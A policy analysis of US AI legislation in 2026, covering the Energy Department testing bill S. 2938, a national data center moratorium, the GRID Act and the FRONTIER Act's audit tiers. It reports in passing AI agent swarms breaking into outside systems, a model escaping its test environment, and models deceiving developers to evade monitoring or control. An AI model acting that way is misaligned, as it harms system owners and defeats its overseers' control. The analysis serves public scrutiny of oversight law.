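The bill does not explain why the Energy Department should run the program, but Biometric Update pointed to the department's supercomputers and its experience of national security research. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so it already has the secure buildings and cleared scientists that classified testing requires. The Commerce Department's testing center, the most likely alternative, has fewer of both.

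The drawback of S. 2938 is secrecy. Hawley said that it would leave both Congress and the American people better informed, but the tests could be classified, the reports would go to the developers, and the plan would go to Congress. Nothing in the text requires the Energy Department to publish any of them. Roll Call reported that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, praised her own bill for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", a criticism that also applies to S. 2938.

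Collecting model weights is riskier than collecting paperwork because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can usually train away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. If the department held the weights of every leading American model, it would become a very attractive target for foreign spies. The bill does not specify where the department should store the weights, who could use them, when it should delete them, or whether outside assessors could have copies. S. 5616, by contrast, included security standards for developers.

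Coyle raised a different worry, that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing what it collects, including under the Freedom of Information Act. Existing law deals with much of this, because that act exempts classified information and trade secrets, and a separate criminal statute punishes officials who disclose trade secrets without authority. Theft is the more serious danger. The secretary could reduce it by testing models on the developers' own computers, which the bill allows because requests "may include" weights but don't have to.

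The bill also provides no new money, as Coyle noted, whereas S. 5616 authorized $50 million. The program would need enough computing power to run the largest models, and red teams with expertise "comparable to sophisticated malicious actors". AI companies pay people with that expertise very well. Unlike a licensing law, S. 2938 would let a developer release its model while the department was still looking for staff, so the shortage would mostly hurt the people the bill is supposed to protect. The secretary could request more funding in the plan, but the first plan would not be due for nearly a year.

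### What a compute threshold misses

Better algorithms could erode the bill's threshold well before the program ends. Suppose that they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, which is a cautious assumption for recent language models. After *t* years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes

C(t) = 10^26 / 2^t

By the end of the seven-year program, a developer could use about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than one percent of the threshold, to reproduce a model the program had covered. The department would have no right to see the new model, even though it would have the same capabilities.

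Developers can also train a model faster by distillation, which means training it on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model may need only a tiny fraction of the computing. S. 2938 does not specify whether the larger model's training counts toward the smaller one's total, or how to count a model that one company trains and another trains further. The bill's definition of computing power makes the question harder because it covers the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI, while the threshold is supposed to concern training alone.

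The total compute used to train a model also doesn't measure how people use the finished model, and it is the same whether one copy runs or a thousand. In the summer of 2026, large groups of AI agents broke into outside systems, and part of the danger came from how many of them worked together.

The threshold also errs in the other direction, because it would cover a growing number of models. When the Romney group published its framework in April 2024, no model had yet been trained with more than 10^26 operations. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3 had passed that figure by early 2025, months before Hawley and Blumenthal filed their bill. Nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many models exceed it now, because most leading developers do not publish their training compute. But the flagship models of the largest American developers in late 2026 are almost certainly above it, because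 chips have become several times faster since 2023. Models above the threshold, which Biometric Update described as deliberately high, are becoming ordinary, and each new one would add to the work of a program with no budget.

These faults matter less in S. 2938 than they would in a licensing law. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer has to join a program and hand over some files, which is inconvenient but does not keep the model off the market. Missing a dangerous model is a much more serious error. This is a reason to keep the compute threshold but also cover models below it based on what they can do. The secretary could propose this change, but Congress and the president would have to agree.

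### Supporters, opponents and a second draft

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, backed the bill the day it was introduced. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who called the bill "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails". Carson argued that if AI companies are right that they are building something smarter than people, the government needs to oversee it.

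Reason, a libertarian magazine, took the opposite view, arguing that the bill would make developers spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of staying ahead of foreign competitors. It also said Hawley exaggerated the threat to jobs. The argument about cost would be stronger if the bill required approval. Handing over files would cost little for a company that can afford 10^26 operations. The risk that the files could be stolen is a bigger drawback, which Reason did not discuss.

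Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quoted in Biometric Update, said of laws of this kind that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", since some dangers appear only once many people are using a model. He also wanted developers to report harmful incidents after release. S. 2938 provides for yearly updates to Congress but has no system for reporting incidents.

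The large AI companies do not appear to have taken public positions on the bill. Before it was introduced, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers disclose how they test powerful models and plan to reduce the risks. Disclosure would be a lighter requirement than handing over model weights.

In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a long draft AI bill that copies most of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Its full title is *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry*, which forms the acronym "TRUMP AMERICA AI". The draft leaves the bill number and committee blank.

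Title VI of Blackburn's draft repeats S. 2938 almost word for word, including the threshold, the $1 million fine, the nationalization clause and the faulty sunset. It drops the opening statement of purposes and takes its definition of AI from an existing statute. Its heading is "Risk-based framework for AI systems", although it sorts systems only by how much computing went into them.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is a stand-alone measure that leaves state AI laws in place. Blackburn's draft puts the copied provisions in a package of 17 titles, so a senator who liked the testing program might have to accept many other measures to get it. The last title includes a section on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Other titles would repeal Section 230, impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, and let people sue over harm from AI products.

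### The push for a vote

S. 2938 has not advanced since the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed one cosponsor, a Democrat (Blumenthal). By June 2026 there was a second, whom LegisLetter's *S. 2938* identifies only as a Republican from Tennessee. This is almost certainly Blackburn, because the same page shows that one cosponsor sits on the Commerce Committee, and she is the only Tennessee senator who does. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is a member, which makes it harder for them to get a markup. The bill has no known companion in the House. The House could still take up a text that the Senate had passed, but a companion would have given the bill sponsors there.

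Hawley has had more success with other AI bills. On 30 April 2026 the Judiciary Committee, on which he sits, unanimously approved his GUARD Act, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from his office. The act would ban AI companions for minors. Senators evidently agree more readily on protecting children from AI than on testing frontier models.

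The break-ins of summer 2026 gave the sponsors a new argument. In September they wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that such agents could damage computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley made a milder case to Roll Call, saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

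The Senate's Republican leaders were not persuaded. John Barrasso, the majority whip, told Roll Call that he saw no AI proposal ready for a vote. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was considering a markup on AI but was working on the Thune–Klobuchar bill and doubted that the parties would agree. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed Hawley's bill as one of three AI bills with no timetable. She quotes Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing the election security and budget bills that Congress had not finished.

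By then some advocates wanted more than S. 2938 offers. On 16 September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders setting out its minimum terms for any federal law: binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no ban on stronger state laws. The coalition did not mention S. 2938, which meets only the last of these terms. The bill would create no binding standards for models, and it provides for independent assessments only "to the extent feasible".

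Blumenthal appealed for support again on 30 September, at a hearing on AI agents that Hawley chaired. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Democrats on the subcommittee wanted mandatory standards and reviews, while most of Hawley's fellow Republicans talked about competition with China. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, recommended compulsory evaluations during development and internal use. S. 2938 does not require these, but it could accommodate them because its duties start with the training run. Sam Altman declined an invitation to attend. OpenAI said afterward that it looked forward to working with Hawley and others on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not mention S. 2938.

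The day before the hearing, Hawley had also announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to those who commit crimes through AI agents. Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified at the hearing, wanted Congress to go further by adopting strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless. Liability would complement S. 2938 fairly well, because a developer that ignored a damning federal test report would struggle to convince a jury that it had been careful.

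In November, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley urged his party to act on AI before it gave up the Senate majority. His plans now included a national moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). A moratorium goes well beyond the bill on data centers' power costs that he and Blumenthal introduced in February. S. 2938 was still in committee in early December and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

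## The data center moratorium bill

On 25 March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill to impose a national moratorium on AI data centers, an idea Hawley took up later. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) described the bill as the first of its kind. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. It sets no rules for AI models. Its sponsors want to slow AI development by limiting the supply of computing power.

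Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with Sanders in March and filed the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. Her text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same operative sections as the Senate's. The March announcement, the Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), ends its list of things that AI threatens with "the future of humanity". The June release, the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability", although the original phrase is still in the bill.

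### Which data centers count

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an AI data center is all the buildings and equipment under common ownership or control on one site or on connected sites. It must also meet one of two tests:

- Companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. This test has no minimum power level.
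- Its power capacity or peak load is above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. That is small for a new AI data center, but enough to train a frontier model slowly. Suppose that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, like a leading chip of 2023. Then

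20,000 kW / 1.4 kW ≈ 14,000 chips

14,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 operations per second

and the site would reach 10^26 operations in just under seven months. Newer chips would get there sooner.

The power test lets officials classify a site without finding out what its computers are doing. But it also covers machines with little connection to commercial AI, such as large cryptocurrency mines with liquid cooling. El Capitan, the Energy Department supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and also has liquid cooling. The bill makes no exception for the government, so the department could not upgrade El Capitan.

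Construction and upgrading could not "commence or proceed", so work would stop at half-built sites and could not start at planned ones. The bill does not define upgrading. Ocasio-Cortez's release describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing data centers, which suggests new halls and more power, but the bill seems to go further. It defines a data center to include server racks and other equipment, so replacing a rack of old chips with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade even if the building stayed the same.

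### Enforcement

The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fine or other penalty for building despite the moratorium. Withholding permits is a weak threat, because data centers get most of their permits from state and local governments. The Justice Department could ask a court to order a company to stop, and a large construction site is hard to hide. But an administration that wants more data centers, as Trump's does, might not seek a court order.

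The secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering subjects such as water and energy use, noise, wages and financing. Each report would have to include a certification that the data center had used no government subsidies. Many owners could not truthfully provide one, because states commonly give data centers tax breaks. In Texas, the cost of the sales tax exemption is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

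### How the moratorium would end

Congress would have to pass one or more laws ensuring that:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future.
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI. This includes policies to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New or upgraded AI data centers do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They must create union jobs and receive no subsidies, and the communities affected must be able to reject them.

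The requirement for review and approval is licensing, and it is much broader than Altman or the Romney group proposed. It has no compute threshold and applies to "artificial intelligence products", which could include spam filters. No agency could review all of these, so Congress would have to define the term narrowly. The condition on jobs is harder to meet, because no law can guarantee that a technology will not displace workers.

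Even if Congress did all of this, the moratorium would continue unless one of the new laws expressly ended it. It has no expiry date, and no official could waive it. However, one Congress cannot bind the next, so the conditions have only political force. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them.

The main obstacle to lifting the moratorium would be the Senate's 60-vote requirement, which would let 41 senators block any bill to end it. This is the best feature of the sponsors' strategy. AI companies can now carry on when Congress does nothing, but under the moratorium they would need Congress to act, which would give them a reason to help write safety rules. The weakness is that senators who simply dislike data centers would have the same power, and could block a good AI safety law because it would let construction resume.

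### How much it would slow AI

Existing data centers would keep running under the bill, so a developer could still train a more powerful model on the chips it already had and release it without any test. The agents that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 also ran on chips that were already installed. Sanders later addressed the models directly in a bill to ban superintelligence.

The moratorium would still stop a lot of construction. The United States had 62,242 megawatts of data center capacity in March 2026, according to S&P Global, which projects 151,734 megawatts by 2030, an increase of about 89,000. These totals include ordinary data centers and do not separate out sites above the 20-megawatt threshold. Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers, counts 571 buildings under construction on 276 campuses. The ten largest campuses would draw about 30,000 megawatts in total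 when complete, and the smallest of the ten, at 1,723 megawatts, is 86 times the threshold.

Estimates of how much capacity will open soon are less certain. Sightline Climate, a research firm, expected about 12 gigawatts to come online in 2026 but found only about 5 under construction. SemiAnalysis, which checks construction sites against satellite images, thinks 5 gigawatts is far too low, because the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. *Q4 2026 Data Center Activity Report* (Hispa, 2026) counted 819 project announcements from January through October, more than in all of 2025.

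A rough calculation shows what a freeze would do to AI progress. The useful computing available to developers is proportional to

P × e × a

where P is the power supply, e the number of operations that chips perform per unit of energy, and a the efficiency of the algorithms. On S&P Global's projection, P grows about 2.4-fold in four years. Suppose that e rises by a third each year and a doubles. Without a moratorium, useful computing would then grow about 120-fold by 2030. If the bill froze only the power supply, developers would reach that level about 11 months late. If it also stopped them from installing better chips, the delay would be about three years. The meaning of "upgrading" therefore matters more than the 20-megawatt threshold.

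The true delay could well be longer, since power for AI is growing faster than power for data centers as a whole, and researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. But under every version of the calculation, progress would continue at a slower pace. Companies that already own many data centers might not mind a moratorium much, because their capacity would become more valuable and new competitors could not build their own.

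### Moving abroad, and China

To keep companies from building their data centers in other countries instead, section 4 of the bill would require the commerce secretary to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale elsewhere. The ban would cover semiconductors, computers, networking equipment and data storage. It would also apply to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country. Only countries with laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium would be exempt. Sanders's office said the ban would stop a "global race" to eliminate jobs or build a destructive AI.

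The export ban would at first apply to practically the whole world. No country combines government approval of AI products in general, sharing of AI companies' wealth and all the required conditions on data centers. The ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as American adversaries. American chipmakers could not supply new AI data centers at home or abroad, which might slow AI more than the construction halt. The drafting is careless, because the bill's definition of an AI data center applies only to section 3, and the Commerce Department would have to decide what the term means in the export ban.

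This is a fairly good answer to the worry about relocation, since an American company could rent existing computers overseas but would struggle to fill a new building with American chips. It is a poor answer to the worry about China, which makes its own AI chips and already faces American export controls. Foreign customers who could no longer buy from Nvidia might turn to Chinese suppliers. S&P Global puts China's data center capacity at 34,015 megawatts. If that grew by 25 percent a year, the rate implied by the American projection, it would pass a frozen American total in under three years. Capacity in megawatts is only a rough guide to AI computing, but House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning about losing the lead to China has some basis.

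The findings in S. 4214 cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporters of a pause or slowdown, but both said they would support it if other countries did the same. The bill would take effect whether or not any other country joined.

### Jobs, half-built sites and the grid

The industry's other main objections are economic. In ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, warned that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies, and said that data centers encourage investment in American manufacturing. Construction work is also at stake. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* values the projects due to start in the last quarter of 2026 at $160 billion.

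The sponsors reply that AI could destroy jobs. Their findings quote a prediction by Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, that AI would eliminate half of the country's white-collar jobs within a decade. But those are office jobs, and construction workers would lose theirs first. Construction unions have an interest in more building, while unions of office workers have more to fear from AI itself. The bill offers construction unions project labor agreements and prevailing wages, but only after the moratorium ends.

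Owners of half-built sites would probably sue for compensation. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a temporary, 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking of property, but the halt in S. 4214 has no fixed end.

The effect on the electric grid is harder to judge. Supporters of the moratorium argue that data centers strain the grid and raise household bills, and a pause would slow the growth in demand. But large customers also help pay for power lines and plants. If a utility has already built a line for a campus that the law then stops, other customers could have to pay for it. The bill does not address this. In mid-2026, developers were planning 189 gigawatts of gas-fired power for data centers, according to *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026). That is three times the capacity of all the data centers then in operation,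 and much of it may never be built even without a moratorium. Losing those plants would cost investors money, but sponsors worried about climate change would consider it a benefit.

### Support in Congress

Neither version has advanced. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) shows that Sanders is the Senate bill's only sponsor and that it last went to the Commerce Committee. The House bill started with nine cosponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists 14, all Democrats. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, because of the export ban, to Foreign Affairs. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) had described the proposal as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

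Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, unexpectedly endorsed a national moratorium on the day Ocasio-Cortez filed her version of the bill (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). His party's leaders did not follow. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said it was "certainly not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'"

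By late July Pallone had softened his position. According to *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026), he said he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and hold the moratorium in reserve. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on his committee, said she understood his position but did not support a moratorium: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Pallone is in line to chair the committee in January, which would give him a say over any new version of the House bill. But if he got the data center rules he wants, he would have no obvious reason to insist on federal review of AI products.

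Most Republicans favor building more data centers, and Hawley is an exception. Supporters tried to build momentum after the midterms with a press conference on 17 November, covered in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026). Speakers included Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills reach the House floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine and two newly elected Democrats also backed the halt. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. Its draft letter to members of Congress, on the campaign page *Congress: No New Data Centers!*, cites water, electricity bills and climate change as reasons for a halt and does not mention dangerous models.

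### The November 2026 ballot measures

Voters had given the campaign some encouragement two weeks earlier. On 3 November, 41 local measures to restrict data center construction were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters in nearly 40 towns rejected projects (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Only one town voted in favor of data centers, according to a Bloomberg headline that Political Wire also quoted. The states included California, Florida, Illinois and New Jersey (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*), so the opposition was not confined to one region or party.

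These results are strong evidence that people do not want data centers near them, but much weaker evidence that they want a national halt. The towns were not a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where a project has already made people angry. Voters were also deciding only about their own communities. They were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). An Associated Press report carried by ABC News added that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters in the midterms.

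Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 favored stronger regulation or restrictions, but only 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to the tracking project Data Center Watch. David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, at first opposed any moratorium but backed one after his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line. OpenAI responded two days after the election with new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked policymakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds".

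### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on power costs

On 11 February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill closer to what these voters were complaining about, the Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, S. 3852. The Office of Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026) gives the act's purpose as keeping the companies' costs off consumers' bills.

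The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026) covers private data centers with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. Unlike S. 4214, it exempts data centers that federal agencies own or that contractors run for them. Starting 180 days after enactment, a new data center would have to get all its electricity, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid. Existing ones could stay connected for up to ten years after enactment if the energy secretary certified each year that they did not raise other customers' rates. An owner could meet this condition by paying credits to offset any increase. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day, whereas S. 4214 has no penalty.

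Under the GRID Act, a company that built its own power plants could build as many data centers as it liked and train any model in them. The bill would slow AI only indirectly, through the money and time it takes to build power plants. This could seriously delay a campus the size of Meta's Hyperion, which would draw 6,500 megawatts when complete. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that the bill quickly divided AI and energy interests. E&E News' *Trump wants to move on data centers* ranked it among the more aggressive proposals in Congress.

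The GRID Act went to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee and, like the moratorium bill, will lapse in January. In July, the House Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved a milder bill on the same subject, the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would require states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the electricity infrastructure they need, though states could decide against it.

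## The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, is before the House committee that approved the Ratepayer Protection Act. It would make the largest AI developers hire federally licensed auditors, and would let the commerce secretary halt a model that threatens a catastrophe. It would also stop states from enforcing some of their own AI safety rules, which has caused most of the controversy. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two colleagues from each party.

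### From 269 pages to 74

The bill began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the same six members released on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft included provisions from a dozen bipartisan bills, on subjects ranging from AI fraud to liquid cooling for computers. It would also have required more disclosure when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

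The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee. In July the sponsors filed only the part on frontier models, after rewriting much of it. The main differences between the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are as follows:

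| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
| Money authorized | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Who needs a licensed auditor | Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
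| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Expiry of the main provisions | After three years | None |

The bill is stricter than the draft on small developers and emergencies. The draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, while the bill gives every frontier model developer some basic duties. But far fewer companies would need a licensed auditor under the bill. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the six sponsors, praised this focus on "the handful of companies"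 at the frontier.

Losing the money weakens the bill. CAISI received only $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the draft would have raised that nearly sevenfold. The bill requires the new under secretary to write several sets of rules and supervise an industry of auditors, but it provides no budget beyond fees to cover the cost of a developer registry. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote, whereas the official in charge under S. 5616, the Romney group's 2024 bill, would have needed Senate confirmation.

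### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the bill's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to contribute in one of these ways:

- It gives someone help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
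- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition includes loss of control, which S. 5616 left out, and omits the effects on jobs and civil liberties that Hawley and Blumenthal put in S. 2938. The words "single incident" are new since June and exclude harm that builds up gradually. If AI agents defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat the fraud as a million incidents rather than one.

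### The duties of each tier

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A weather model would therefore be exempt, unlike under S. 2938. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- A *frontier developer* is any entity that has trained a frontier model or started to. It must publish a transparency report, commonly called a model card, before or when it deploys a new model. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on it, and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. The developer must also report serious safety incidents to the government.
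- A *large frontier developer* has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. It must also register with the Commerce Department and send it a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally.
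- A *very large frontier developer* has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed independent verification organization.

Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The tiers reduce a problem in the earlier bills, which could impose the same burden on a small firm that adapts an open-weight model as on the company that built it. The small firm might still count as a frontier developer under H.R. 9925, but it would mostly have to publish a model card and report incidents.

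The thresholds leave a serious gap because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A lab could raise $20 billion from investors, spend it all on training and remain in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. If it used its models only internally, it would not need to publish a model card, since the bill defines deployment as giving outsiders access. Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, announced that it would release no product before superintelligence. The bill would let the government stop such a company in an emergency, but would give officials few ways to find out about the emergency.

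The under secretary may raise the compute threshold by regulation but may not lower it. Yet the bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold.

### Frameworks, incidents and whistleblowers

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects the model's weights from theft, and responds to incidents. The first frameworks would be due a year after enactment. The under secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

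Because a developer would have to comply with its own framework, breaking a safety promise would become illegal, with a fine of up to $1 million a day. Under the September accord, breaking such a promise is not illegal. The developer could still weaken its framework down to the federal minimum, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register but gives the under secretary no power to reject them, so registration is weaker than a license. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the developer's main owners. The fine for not registering is only $10,000 a day.

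Developers must report theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. When the bill came out in the summer of 2026, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor, said that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that week and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

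The June draft also counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. Read literally, that included every successful jailbreak, and would have sent the government more reports than it could handle. Dropping that provision was sensible, but the bill should define "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent that briefly ignores an instruction to one that copies itself onto outside computers.

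The draft would have protected employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting violations of federal law on AI. Workers fired for reporting could have won reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could have waived these rights. H.R. 9925 omits these protections, which matters because a developer's staff would often be the first to know that it had hidden an incident. The bill lets members of the public, including employees, report incidents confidentially, but an employer that identified the source could fire that person without violating it. Obernolte has a separate whistleblower bill, H.R. 3460, one of the dozen DLA Piper lists.

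### How an auditor gets a license and a client

The auditor that a large developer hires each year only checks whether the company is following its framework, and needs no license. A verification organization has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. H.R. 9925 requires a license for that work, and none for building or releasing a model. The process would go like this:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary writes the licensing rules, including rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of funding.
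2. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and the qualifications of its staff.
3. The under secretary grants a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate. Panels of experts can advise on this.
4. Each very large developer hires a licensed organization. The deadline is one year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client, or 90 days after the developer enters the top tier, if that is later.
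5. The developer gives the organization unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. It can impose reasonable security rules, but the organization must describe any important limits on its access in its report.
6. The organization assesses the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including those for internal use. At least every six months, it sends a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days.

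Government delay would leave developers operating without an assessment, but it would not keep their models off the market, as it would if the models themselves needed licenses. Even if the under secretary licensed an organization on the day the rules came out, the first regular report might not arrive until about two years after enactment, allowing six months for the rules, a year to hire the organization and six months for its report.

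The bill does not specify who pays the organization. It requires a developer to "retain" one, which implies that the developer pays, as companies pay their auditors. The developer would also choose the organization, and nothing in the bill stops it from switching to a more lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and they gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

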